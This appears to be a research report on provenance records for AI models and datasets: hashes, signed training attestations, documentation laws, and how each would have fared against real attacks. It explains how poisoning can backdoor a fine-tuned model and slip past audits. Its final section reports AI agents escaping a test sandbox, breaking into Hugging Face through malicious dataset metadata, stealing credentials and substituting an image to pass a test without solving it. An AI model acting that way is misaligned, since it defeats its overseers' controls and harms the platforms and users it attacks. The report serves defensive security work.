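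A perceptual hash stays similar when an image changes only slightly, so using one would keep more of the data. COYO-700M, one of the ten datasets, includes perceptual hashes. But an attacker can make a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original, so these hashes protect mainly against accidental changes. Publishers could avoid the problem by distributing the images themselves, but storage is expensive, and copyright and privacy law often prevent it.

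Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six of the datasets now include hashes of the images. Four of the six are from LAION, which had previously published hashes only of the addresses and captions. The researchers also added a hash check to the program that most people use to download such datasets, but users have to turn it on.

Experience with two older collections of face photographs suggests that many people won't check hashes even when they are available. Both collections had hashes but no official download program. For each collection, the researchers looked at the six most popular unofficial programs and found only one that could check the hashes. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

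## Attestations of how a model was trained

If B's publisher signs its files and the firm checks the signature before loading them, the firm knows it has the publisher's files. But the publisher could have trained B on D plus 200 messages of its own and left the extra messages out of the model card, or started from a model other than A. Signing the card wouldn't rule this out, because the publisher can sign a false statement.

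An attestation listing a training run's inputs and outputs is better evidence than a signed model card only if the signer observed the training and has no reason to lie about it.

### An attestation for model B

Two formats from ordinary software can hold most of this information. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines the outer part, which ties a claim to particular files by their hashes. The claim itself can follow the provenance format of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an OpenSSF project. A shortened attestation for B might look like this, with short labels where a real file has full web addresses:

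```json
{
  "_type": "in-toto-statement-v1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "pytorch_model.bin", "digest": { "sha256": "9be0...71d3" } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "slsa-provenance-v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "fine-tuning-job",
      "externalParameters": { "epochs": 3, "learningRate": "0.00002" },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        { "name": "model-a", "digest": { "sha256": "c27e...40b9" } },
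        { "name": "dataset-d", "digest": { "sha256": "61fd...e85a" } },
        { "name": "train.py", "digest": { "sha256": "0a94...7cc2" } },
        { "name": "container-image", "digest": { "sha256": "f3b8...196d" } }
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "example-training-service" },
      "metadata": { "invocationId": "job-4417" }
    }
  }
}
```

The "subject" is B's weights. The dependencies are A, D, the training script and the container image, which holds the operating system and libraries. The "externalParameters" are the settings that the publisher chose, and the "builder" is whoever ran the job. The firm would check the attestation in three steps:

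1. It confirms that the signature belongs to the builder, and that it trusts this builder.
2. It hashes its own copy of B and compares the result with the subject.
3. It hashes the public copies of A and D and compares the results with the dependencies.

The third step shows which version of D the publisher used, which a lineage record often does not specify. If the hash matches the version of D from before the public web form opened, no stranger's message reached B through that form.

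The weak point of such an attestation is its reliance on the builder. *package v1*, a code library that defines the SLSA fields, states that the builder's identity implies how accurate and complete the list of inputs is. SLSA has levels of increasingly strong guarantees, but listing every dependency is only "best effort" at least through the third build level. If the training script downloaded an extra file of messages during the run, the attestation should list that file but might not.

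If B's publisher trained B on its own computers and signed as the builder, the firm would again have only the publisher's word. The research systems differ mainly in who takes the builder's place.

### A training service as the witness

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that trains the model and writes the record itself. A developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and the settings, but no code. The platform runs a fixed training procedure in an isolated container, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs both an in-toto record and an AIBOM. A developer could still add 200 messages to D before uploading it, but the hash would differ from that of the public D.

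The platform does not let developers run their own training code, because they could use it to falsify the record. It accepts only certain TensorFlow jobs on tables and images, so it could not have trained B, which sorts text.

The firm would also have to trust the platform's operator. A single key signs every record, so anyone who stole it could forge a record for any model. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest keeping keys in dedicated hardware and giving each organisation its own. They also acknowledge that a starting model can contain code that runs when the platform loads it, so a malicious one could attack the system that is supposed to observe the training. The platform uses a safer loading mode and isolated containers to reduce this risk.

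Making the record took about 0.4 seconds per job, whether the training took 13 seconds or almost four minutes. The inventory was also small compared with the model and data. But the timing test varied only the number of passes through the data, which doesn't change how much there is to hash, so it is weak evidence of how long making the record would take for a dataset of several terabytes.

### Trusted hardware

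A firm that doesn't trust the company whose computers trained a model can rely on the processor instead. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area where a program runs without interference from the rest of the computer or from its owner. The chip can sign a hash of the program running there, using a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The firm then has to trust the manufacturer, such as Intel, but not the company that owns the computers.

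*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) applies this to every stage from data preparation to deployment. Each stage runs in a protected virtual machine and produces a signed record, which goes into a log that nobody can change undetected. Each record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so the firm could trace B back to the cleaning of D. It could trace A's history only if A's developer had used the same system.

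The tests involved fine-tuning BERT and a model that ranks search results, including versions built on models of about two billion parameters. This is close to what B's publisher did. The system added less than 8% to training time, a figure that Spoczynski and colleagues call preliminary. They leave attestation of graphics processors and training across several machines to future work. This is a serious gap, because developers train most large language models on many graphics processors.

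*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses a TEE to support individual entries in a model card. Its proof of training binds together the hashes of the model, its architecture, the training data and the settings. Other attestations cover a test result or the make-up of a dataset. B's publisher could prove that B scored 94% on a test set with a particular hash. If that test set contained poisoned messages with false labels, the 94% would be correct but misleading.

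Laminator can also attest that an answer came from a model with a particular hash. A firm using a hosted model could then tell if the provider had replaced it, which it couldn't learn from an inventory. In tests on small models, this attestation added between 29 and 127 milliseconds to each answer.

Duddu and colleagues found that the proof of training added at most 0.32% to the running time of training that already took place inside a TEE on an ordinary processor. One model with about two million parameters needed almost two and a half days for five passes through 37,500 film reviews, and the proof added about an eighth of a second. They did not report how long the same training takes outside the TEE, so moving training into one could add much more than 0.32%.

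Purely mathematical proofs would remove the need to trust a chip maker, but they are slow. Duddu and colleagues cite a test of a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation is correct without revealing the data. In that test, a single pass of training on about 262,000 records took 72 seconds for logistic regression, a simple kind of model.

Trusted hardware can also fail, because anyone who extracts a chip's signing key can forge attestations. Duddu and colleagues cite Foreshadow, a 2018 attack that extracted these keys from Intel's technology, and leave defences against such attacks to chip makers. Spoczynski and colleagues' threat model excludes physical attacks and attacks that infer secrets from a chip's behaviour.

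### Signed inventories

*TAIBOM* defines linked records for datasets, training code, settings, weights and the finished system, signed by many different parties. The firm would have to trust the dataset providers and the authorities that issue signatures. The paper lists detecting data poisoning as one use, but comparing hashes only reveals changes made after someone signed the data. TAIBOM also has no procedure yet for withdrawing signatures that depend on a dataset later found to be poisoned, so B's record could keep passing every check after the discovery.

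For datasets too large to sign in full, *TAIBOM* suggests signing a sample of the data blocks. This would detect widespread corruption more reliably than a careful attacker's changes to a few blocks. If the sample covered 1% of the blocks and an attacker altered ten, the sample would have about a 10% chance of including any of the altered blocks.

*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* presents a system for secure research environments, which hold sensitive data such as health records. Software agents record the libraries, the model's hash and the hash of the results before, during and after a job. But the paper's example identifies the training data only by name and ID number, so the entry would stay the same if someone altered the data and kept the ID. The checking program printed in the paper tests whether entries have the right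 format and would accept any text as a hash.

The paper's reproducibility figure of 98.7% measures how closely the researchers could rebuild the software environment elsewhere. This helps find vulnerable libraries, but even a perfect rebuild doesn't show that the entry for the training data is true.

### How far the systems have been tested

| System | Whom the firm must trust | What the record covers | Test | Measured cost |
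|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vandendriessche and colleagues | The platform's operator | One training run | Small jobs on one computer with a consumer graphics card | About 0.4 seconds per job |
| Spoczynski and colleagues | The chip maker; operators of the log and checking service | Data preparation to deployment | Fine-tuning of models with up to about two billion parameters | Under 8% of training time |
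| Duddu and colleagues | The chip maker; any outside certifiers | Training, dataset make-up, test results, single answers | Models with up to 14.7 million parameters | At most 0.32% for training, 2.05% for dataset make-up and 0.35% for test results; 29 to 127 milliseconds per single answer; all excluding the cost of the TEE |
| *TAIBOM* | Dataset providers and signing authorities | Data, code, settings, weights and the finished system | No performance test | None reported |
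| *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* | The research environment's operator | Software, model and results; data by name | A cancer prediction model in a simulated environment | 2.3 seconds per inventory to look up vulnerabilities |

Only Atlas was tested at a realistic scale for a product like the firm's, and none of the five came near the scale at which a large developer trains a new model. Storage is probably a minor problem because hashes are short, but only Vandendriessche and colleagues compared the size of the records with the size of the models and data.

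### Checking a training claim afterwards

An auditor can also test a developer's claim after training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call this a proof of training data. The developer gives the auditor the training data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. The auditor must keep all of it secret.

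Repeating the whole run would be the most direct check, but for a large model it would take as much computation as the original training. Choi and colleagues instead use several tests that need less computation. For the first, the developer must compute a value from the hashes of all the examples before training, and use it to set the random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one example produces a completely different order, which makes it very hard to find a second, harmless-looking dataset that would actually produce the same weights.

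The next test relies on the fact that a model briefly does better on text it has just seen. Loss measures how badly a model predicts a piece of text, so the auditor can calculate

$$M = \text{average loss on unseen text} - \text{average loss on the claimed text}$$

Suppose that $M$ is 0.00 at one checkpoint. At the next, the loss is 3.20 on unseen text and 3.12 on the text that the developer claims to have trained on between the two checkpoints, so $M$ has risen to 0.08. The model probably trained on that text. If $M$ had stayed at zero, the claim would be suspect.

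The auditor also measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints, and repeats the training for any stretch that looks odd. The new tests use about 1.3% of the original computation when the auditor samples 1% of the data, but repeating stretches requires more. Choi and colleagues tried the tests mainly on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. The memory effect also appeared in public models with up to a billion parameters, and it was clearer in the larger ones.

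| False claim | Caught? | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| The developer joins the checkpoints of two different runs | Yes | A jump in the weights, and no memory of earlier data |
| The developer invents checkpoints by blending two real ones | Yes | No memory of the claimed data |
| The developer skips 5% or more of the data in a stretch | Flagged | Weaker memory; repeating the stretch can confirm it |
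| The developer hides a large amount of extra data | Yes | An unusually large change in the weights; a different result on repetition |
| The developer hides a little extra data in a few stretches | No | – |
| The developer makes a small direct change to the weights | No | – |

An attacker who wanted to put a backdoor in B would use one of the last two methods. The 200 hidden messages would add only 0.1% to D's 200,000. The memory test can't find them, because the auditor can only test text it knows about. If the messages were all in one of 18 stretches and the auditor repeated three at random, it would repeat that stretch only a sixth of the time. Even then, it might mistake the messages' effect for the small differences hardware causes between two honest runs.

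B also differs from the models in these experiments because its publisher probably made several passes through a fairly small dataset. Choi and colleagues say the memory tests may need adjusting for such training. But fine-tuning on 200,000 short messages takes little enough computation that an auditor could probably repeat the whole run. This would be a stronger check than sampling, provided that B's publisher had kept the script, the settings and the order of the data.

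### Truthful records of poisoned data

None of these methods shows that the training data was safe. If an attacker had sent poisoned messages through D's web form, a training service would still hash D correctly, and a TEE would still run the correct program. An auditor who repeated the training would get B again, including its backdoor. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that data in a valid format but with malicious content "will evade detection", and *TAIBOM* warns that "trusted" does not mean secure.

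With a reliable attestation, a publisher can no longer secretly train on different data and claim to have used D, so any poison has to be in a dataset or parent model that the record identifies. Other people can look for the poison if they can get the data. If the dataset is private, the hash only lets the firm confirm later that a given file is the one the publisher used. Laminator allows an outside certifier to vouch for a private dataset, but the firm would then depend on the certifier's ability to find a few dozen poisoned messages among 200,000.

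The record becomes more useful once someone has found that a version of dataset D is poisoned. Anyone with the hash of that version could search for every model whose attestation contains it, without relying on dataset names or on publishers to remember which data they used.

### Use in practice

In early 2025, Spoczynski and colleagues wrote that SLSA was beginning to be used for fine-tuning models. About a year later, Vandendriessche and colleagues wrote that Google Colab, AWS SageMaker and Kaggle Notebooks, three popular services for training models, had no built-in support for tracking provenance. They describe their own platform as a proof of concept not intended for production. The papers on the other four systems report no routine use either.

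It is unclear how many developers were using training attestations in late 2026, partly because companies can make them for internal use without publishing them. Public adoption is probably low, since even in ordinary software, where the tools are more mature, most packages lack a signed record of how they were published.

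## Laws and official codes that require documentation

The third party that made B would probably break no AI documentation law by publishing it without a model card, lineage entry or signature. The European Union and California have such laws, but they apply mainly to developers of large or generative models, and lawmakers were chiefly concerned with safety, copyright and people's rights. Security agencies have published separate codes that deal directly with hashes, data sources and suppliers, but these are voluntary, like the NIST draft and the G7 list of inventory elements.

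| Instrument | Who documents | Who sees it | Covers security? | Who checks | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | The system's provider | Authorities, on request | Yes | Mostly the provider; national authorities | Law, but does not apply until December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | The model's developer | The AI Office, on request; companies that build on the model | Mainly for the most powerful models | The AI Office | Applies; fines possible since August 2026 |
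| EU AI Act: training summary | The model's developer | Anyone | No | The AI Office | Applies; models from before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| California's AB 2013 | Developers of public generative AI | Anyone | No | No dedicated regulator | Took effect in January 2026; xAI has appealed |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Developers and operators | Mainly companies further down the chain | Yes | No regulator | Voluntary |
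| Allied guidance on data and supply chains | Organisations that build, buy or use AI | Mainly the organisation, its suppliers and its customers | Yes | The organisation itself | Voluntary |

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest rules for systems that could seriously affect people's safety or rights. The firm's product probably isn't one of them, but a similar product that sorted emergency calls would be.

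The provider of such a product would have to write technical documentation before selling it and keep the documentation up to date. The documentation would have to include datasheets on where the training data came from and how people selected, labeled and cleaned it. It would also have to describe any third-party pre-trained models, how the provider changed them, and the provider's cybersecurity measures. A separate article of the Act requires protection against poisoned data and tampered pre-trained components. No other documentation law comes as close to requiring what the firm needs to know about A and D.

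However, the provider can describe only what its suppliers reveal. The Act requires suppliers of components to agree in writing to share the necessary information, but it exempts publishers of free and open-source components, unless those components are general-purpose models. If B had an open licence, its publisher would not have to mention the public web form.

Nobody can yet say how well these duties work, because amendments that took effect in July postponed their start from 2 August 2026. The new date for many systems is 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

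### General-purpose models and the documentation form

Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to prepare documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content.

Most large developers use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. It includes a Model Documentation Form with entries for the model's architecture, distribution, training process, data sources, computing power and energy use. The form marks which entries go to the authorities and which go to companies that build on the model. Two entries are missing from the usual model card: the names of any general-purpose models that the new one derives from, and evidence that the model is authentic, such as a hash. The form has no separate entry on data poisoning.

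The Act adds security duties for models with "systemic risk", those powerful enough to cause large-scale harm. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), developers must test these models against attack, document serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from cyber threats.

Little of this applies in the firm's case. The rules cover A if it is large enough, but D's publisher has no duty to document it because the rules apply to models, not datasets. B's publisher probably has no duty either, because the European Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the extra training uses more than about a third of the original computation. Fine-tuning on 200,000 short messages uses far less.

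An open licence can also remove many of the documentation requirements for A. Arab48 reports that open-source models are exempt from some documentation requirements if they meet certain conditions and do not pose systemic risk, although their developers still need a copyright policy and a training summary. Inspecting A's weights would not show who could add text to its training data, even though openness is meant to make up for the missing documentation.

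### The first enforcement

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It made its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

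In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described two sets of questions from the European Commission. In the first, it asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop humans or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor use after release. The second set, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published a training summary or had not answered the Commission's informal questions.

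The security questions dealt largely with theft. The answers go to the Commission, and even if the firm saw them, it would not learn whether someone had poisoned A's training data.

These requests come before any formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). If a company ignores one, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for not answering. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies.

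A company that builds on someone else's general-purpose model can complain to the European Commission if the developer has not supplied the required documentation. These complaints go through a special channel because the general complaints tool excludes these duties, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A company would struggle to use this channel if the model it built on was itself based on another developer's model, because it may never have heard of the original model and so may not know whom to complain about.

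### The public summary of training content

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the three sections of the six-page template for the public summary. The first identifies the developer, the model and the kinds of data. The second lists the sources, divided into public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. The third covers respect for copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the template is mandatory and applies to open models too.

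The summary is meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, so it has no questions about attacks, but a security reviewer could use some of the answers. For example, the synthetic data section has fields for the models that generated training data. Those models are part of the hidden influence that Chae and colleagues found missing from model cards.

Developers must also list the websites that supplied the most data, as Pinsent Masons explains. This would help if someone later discovered poisoned text on one of those sites. But Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can do damage by taking over expired domains that supply only a tiny share of a dataset, and such domains are unlikely to be on the list.

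Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for accepting broad ranges instead of exact figures on the size and composition of datasets. For security, the lack of hashes is a bigger weakness, because even an exact count would not change if an attacker replaced one example with another.

### Whether the law changed what companies publish

In January 2026, five months after the duty began, Blankvoort and colleagues could find only four summaries, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image company Bria AI. The researchers had looked first for summaries from six leading developers and found none. Microsoft had published a similar document for its Phi-4 model.

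AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which continues the same audit, listed 80 summaries by early December, of which the lab had graded 64. The table shows its results for the six developers that had published nothing in January.

| Developer | Summaries found | Transparency grade | Usefulness grade | Models with no summary found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |
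| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| OpenAI | 7 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| xAI | 2 | C to C+ | C | 0 |

The law very probably caused much of this increase, since the companies are filling in a template that exists only because of it. The threat of fines may have mattered more than the duty itself, because the six developers published nothing the auditors could find while the AI Office had no power to punish them. But this is a before-and-after count with no comparison group. Companies also released many new models during the year, and the auditors had more time to search.

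Gemini 3 Pro is a helpful case because Google published two documents about the same model. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes the model card, which described some of the training data only as data that Google acquires or generates in the course of its business. Because of the law, Google later published a summary as well, but it was mediocre, and the auditors graded it C+ for transparency and C for usefulness.

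The summaries vary widely in quality. Of the 64 graded, 15 received at least a B for transparency, and most of those came from small or open projects. Twenty-seven received a D+ or worse for usefulness. In the Phi-4 document, Microsoft answered a question about public data by saying it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". That document received a D and an F in January and had the same grades in December.

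Feedback has not obviously helped either. Blankvoort and colleagues wrote to the four developers whose summaries they had found, and only the Swiss team had replied by the time they wrote the paper. It promised to take the criticism into account next time. Its next summary received a B+ for transparency, down from an A, and another A+ for usefulness.

The grades come from 242 checks of the document. The auditors grade correctness, among other qualities, but they cannot see the training data, so a false answer could still score well if it is clear. A high grade may also reflect how little a developer had to disclose. Bria AI did well partly because it trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires few details. A developer that licensed D privately might do just as well without mentioning that strangers had contributed to it.

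A company that hasn't published a summary may still be open about its training data. The auditors found no summary for four of IBM's Granite models, yet IBM earned every point for training data in the 2025 transparency index by Wan and colleagues. IBM may well have disclosed more in its own documents than companies that completed the official form.

### California and the trade secrets argument

California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI that is publicly available in the state to post a summary of their training datasets on their websites. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) notes that the summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the datasets contain copyrighted or personal material, when developers collected the data and how they cleaned it.

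Security is not one of the twelve topics, and a summary only has to be "high-level". The collection dates could still help someone work out whether a model was exposed to a known poisoning attack. The law probably doesn't cover B, because B sorts messages and generates nothing.

xAI sued to stop the law in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its argument that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026. As Jones Walker's *When courts become the regulator* stresses, the judge decided only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not rule that the law is constitutional. xAI appealed, and CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* expected a decision before the end of 2026.

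xAI has published two training summaries under European law. If this did it no serious harm, its trade secrets may be less vulnerable than it claims. The C grades suggest another explanation, that a company can meet a summary requirement while revealing very little.

### Public and confidential disclosure

Confidential disclosure to a regulator largely solves the trade secrets problem, because competitors don't see the details. It also suits some security information, since a developer's answer to the Commission about how it prevents theft would be useful to a thief.

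But confidential records are useful only if the regulator has enough skilled staff to read them. Because the summaries are meant to be public, the auditors could discover that dozens were missing or vague. Outsiders cannot see completed Model Documentation Forms, so they cannot tell whether companies fill them in any better. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting California's law, argues that the public needs this information because large companies otherwise control what people can learn about their systems.

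Disclosure to customers wouldn't reach the firm, which has no contract with anyone in the chain.

It would make sense to publish low-risk entries, such as hashes and the names of parent models, and to share sensitive ones, such as how D's publisher checks contributions, only with authorities and known customers. European law doesn't quite follow this division, because developers need not publish the document that contains the form's entry for a hash, even though a hash protects only people who can see it.

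### Codes written for security

The UK government published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards body, turned it into a technical specification that April and later into a European standard, EN 304 223.

Developers who follow the code release hashes of the model components they share, so that recipients can check them. They also document where public training data came from and how they obtained it. According to the code, people are likely to discover poisoning only after training, if at all, so it recommends recording each source's web address and collection date. A developer can then find out whether a reported attack reached its data. If D's publisher had kept a similar record for each message, it could remove everything that arrived through the web form after an attack began.

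The code also places a duty on users. A company that adopts a poorly documented model should justify the decision in writing, assess the risk and add safeguards. For a model like B, this may work better than a duty on the publisher, because the company has more to lose than the publisher and customers can question it much more easily.

Agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand issued *AI Data Security* in May 2025. They advise publishers to attach hashes to raw data, users to verify them, and both to use digital signatures for later changes. They also recommend a signed provenance database that people can add to but not alter. They advise companies that use someone else's foundation model to get assurances that its training data has not been compromised. The model's developer could honestly say it knows of no poisoning, but it could not prove there was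 none.

The Australian government published the supply-chain guidance in October 2025 and revised it in March 2026 with agencies from seven other countries, including NCSC New Zealand. It is the most detailed of these documents on suppliers. It advises organisations to "implement supplier software verification processes", investigate suppliers' security and put cybersecurity requirements in contracts. It also advises them to check models with hashes or signatures and keep a registry of the versions they have tested and approved.

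*Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) lists the changes made in March 2026, which include new sections on quarantining and testing outside data and on testing whether models behave as expected. The firm could follow both pieces of advice without help from B's publisher, even if the model card were blank. It could hold B on an isolated computer and run its own messages through it, though those messages would be unlikely to include the attacker's phrase.

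## Known attacks and what each record would have shown

This section compares these records with several attacks since late 2024 and one large experiment. Public accounts of the attacks rarely mention which records the victims had or checked, so most statements about what a record would have changed are inferences.

### A fake OpenAI model

In May 2026, someone published a Hugging Face repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, that imitated an OpenAI model. Its loading script downloaded a program for stealing credentials. According to CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026), the program looked for Git passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and SSH keys, which people use to log in to other computers. CipherWatch also gives a figure of 244,000 users, which nobody seems to have confirmed. If the number comes from the hub's download counter, it probably includes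 automated downloads and people who never ran the script.

The attacker controlled the repository's page and could copy the real model's card word for word, so no description there was evidence that the repository was genuine. Its place at the top of the trending list may have reassured people, but popularity wasn't evidence of that either.

infosecge points out that without a checksum or signature check, casual users had no easy way to tell that they were downloading from an attacker. A signature would have protected anyone whose software accepted only models signed by OpenAI. The name "Open-OSS" was also a clue, and a user who noticed it wouldn't have needed a signature.

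An inventory could have shortened the search for affected computers, although it could not have stopped the script. A company that had recorded the repository's full name could have found those computers within minutes of the announcement. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reports that the attack had no CVE number, so a scanner that matches inventories against CVE records would have found nothing, and the company would have had to search by name. Analysts quoted by longform.social say such scanners were designed for lists of dependencies, libraries and container images.

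Even a good inventory of a firm's product might have missed the first victims, because developers often try out a model on their own computers before deciding whether to use it in the product. The thief could also use stolen Git passwords to publish altered versions of the victims' own work, so the damage might spread to people who had never heard of the fake model.

### A compromised software package

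Ultralytics is a popular Python package for image recognition. In December 2024, an attacker exploited a flaw in the project to publish versions that secretly used people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. According to Nguyen and colleagues, some developers noticed a discrepancy involving the package on PyPI, the main Python registry, and began to question its integrity. Developers of other projects that used Ultralytics, including ComfyUI and comic-translate, noticed the mining itself. The main discussion on GitHub grew to more than 150 interactions as people worked out what had happened and how to respond.

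A software inventory would probably have helped in this case. Someone running comic-translate may not know that it depends on Ultralytics, but an inventory that includes indirect dependencies would list Ultralytics and its version. The user would still have to hear about the attack, and Nguyen and colleagues cite research showing that a problem can take up to 392 days to reach a public vulnerability database. During an attack like this one, a firm would do better to search its inventory for package names that come up on GitHub than to wait for an automatic alert.

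A lock file containing hashes would have kept the malicious versions out until the firm next updated. Signatures are less reliable here because an attacker who can make a project's own release process build a malicious package can get it a genuine signature and an accurate attestation. Comparing the package with the public source code could still reveal the change.

This attack was also unusually easy to notice because mining uses a lot of computing power. Users would have no such sign of a backdoor in B that affects only messages containing one phrase.

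### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had given them ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards. The agents escaped from the isolated test environment and apparently tried to steal the solutions from Hugging Face. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

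The agents got in by uploading a malicious dataset, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face's servers automatically read uploaded datasets, for example to show a preview of the first rows. The agents used specially written files and configuration data, first to make a server return its own private files and then to make it run commands.

This case is awkward for machine-readable documentation because the configuration itself described the data and where to find it. Such metadata is meant for software to act on without a person reading it first, so metadata from a stranger is a possible way to attack that software. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains that Hugging Face restricted which web addresses a configuration could point to, but not which local files. Software that reads Croissant descriptions or AIBOMs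 needs to treat them as untrusted, like any other upload.

No ordinary record would have revealed the malicious dataset. The agents could have written its datasheet, and its hash would have been correct. A signature would have shown only which account approved the upload, and the agents already had other people's accounts. One agent had found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset. The more useful defences were to process uploads without letting them run code and to limit the damage if one ran code anyway. Hugging Face has since closed the routes that the agents used.

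A configuration error made the intrusion much worse. As noze reports, one stolen credential gave administrator rights across several internal clusters because someone had put a shared account in the wrong group. An inventory of models, datasets and libraries would not normally list that account or its rights.

### Whether the agents altered hosted files

Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with existing public models, datasets or Spaces, which are small hosted applications. This finding has stronger support for some kinds of file than for others.

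| Files | Finding | How investigators established it |
|---|---|---|
| Public models, datasets and Spaces | No evidence of tampering | Apparently from platform logs and the agents' own logs |
| Container images and published packages | Unchanged | Comparison with the expected hashes |
| Private source code | Agents changed one repository, but the change never became part of a release | Hugging Face's review and OpenAI's investigation |
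| Datasets that the agents used for storage | Agents added files | Both companies' investigations, and copies that HiddenLayer collected |

Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside computer the agents had used as a base, and matched them with its own logs. The matched logs are fairly good evidence, but logs can be hard to read. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the agents had encoded the rest. Hugging Face found the others after reproducing the key.

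The hash comparison is more direct, provided that the reference hashes came from somewhere the agents could not write to.

The accounts differ on the source code. noze writes that the review found no unauthorised commits (saved changes) or branches. But OpenAI states that the agents modified a private repository, proposed a change and triggered an automated test, and that the proposal was closed and its branch deleted without a merge or release. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* states the finding more carefully, saying that Hugging Face found no unauthorised change that shipped. It stresses that the agents had permission to write to the code. It also lists several later corrections to Hugging Face's account, none of which reverses the finding about hosted files.

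OpenAI says the agents published new datasets on the hub, used one to send commands to the servers, and reused a public dataset repository to store stolen data. *Dead Drops in Public* (HiddenLayer, 2026) identified two public repositories that the agents had used for storage, and catalogued 544 objects from their contents and past versions. There is no evidence, however, that the agents replaced a model or dataset that other people relied on.

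At the end of July, noze noted that no outside investigator had confirmed Hugging Face's account. OpenAI's later report partly fills this gap, because OpenAI had its own logs and hired the security company CrowdStrike to check key findings. However, Hugging Face and OpenAI both had reasons to hope the damage was small.

Signatures could have made users less dependent on either company. Suppose the firm downloaded B on 12 July, while the agents were inside Hugging Face. If B's publisher had signed version 1.2 in March, and the firm already knew which account should have signed it, the firm could have checked its copy without relying on Hugging Face's logs. Few of the hub's users could have done this, because few publishers sign their models.

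### A substituted image at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents also attacked OpenAI's own software supply chain. On 9 July, some of them exploited a flaw in Artifactory, a service that supplied software packages and container images to the test environment. They made it store an image they controlled under the name of a trusted image from CyberGym, another security test. OpenAI reports that they were trying to get the target computer to run this image, which would have let them complete the test without solving it properly.

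OpenAI found no evidence that anything downloaded or ran the substitute. The incident therefore did not test whether a record would have stopped the attack, but it clearly shows why hashes are useful. If the evaluation software had asked for an image with a particular hash, it could have rejected the substitute despite the trusted name. A signature check would also have worked if the software required a signature from the original image's publisher. An inventory that listed only names would have been misleading, because it would have listed the trusted image even if the computer ran the agents' version.

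Ten days later, agents took control of one of OpenAI's machines through a flaw in its Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The flaw was already public and had a CVE number. The agents identified the kernel version, found that it was vulnerable and adapted a published method of attack. A scanner with an accurate inventory could have matched the kernel version to the flaw and warned OpenAI first, although someone would still have had to notice the warning and update the machine.

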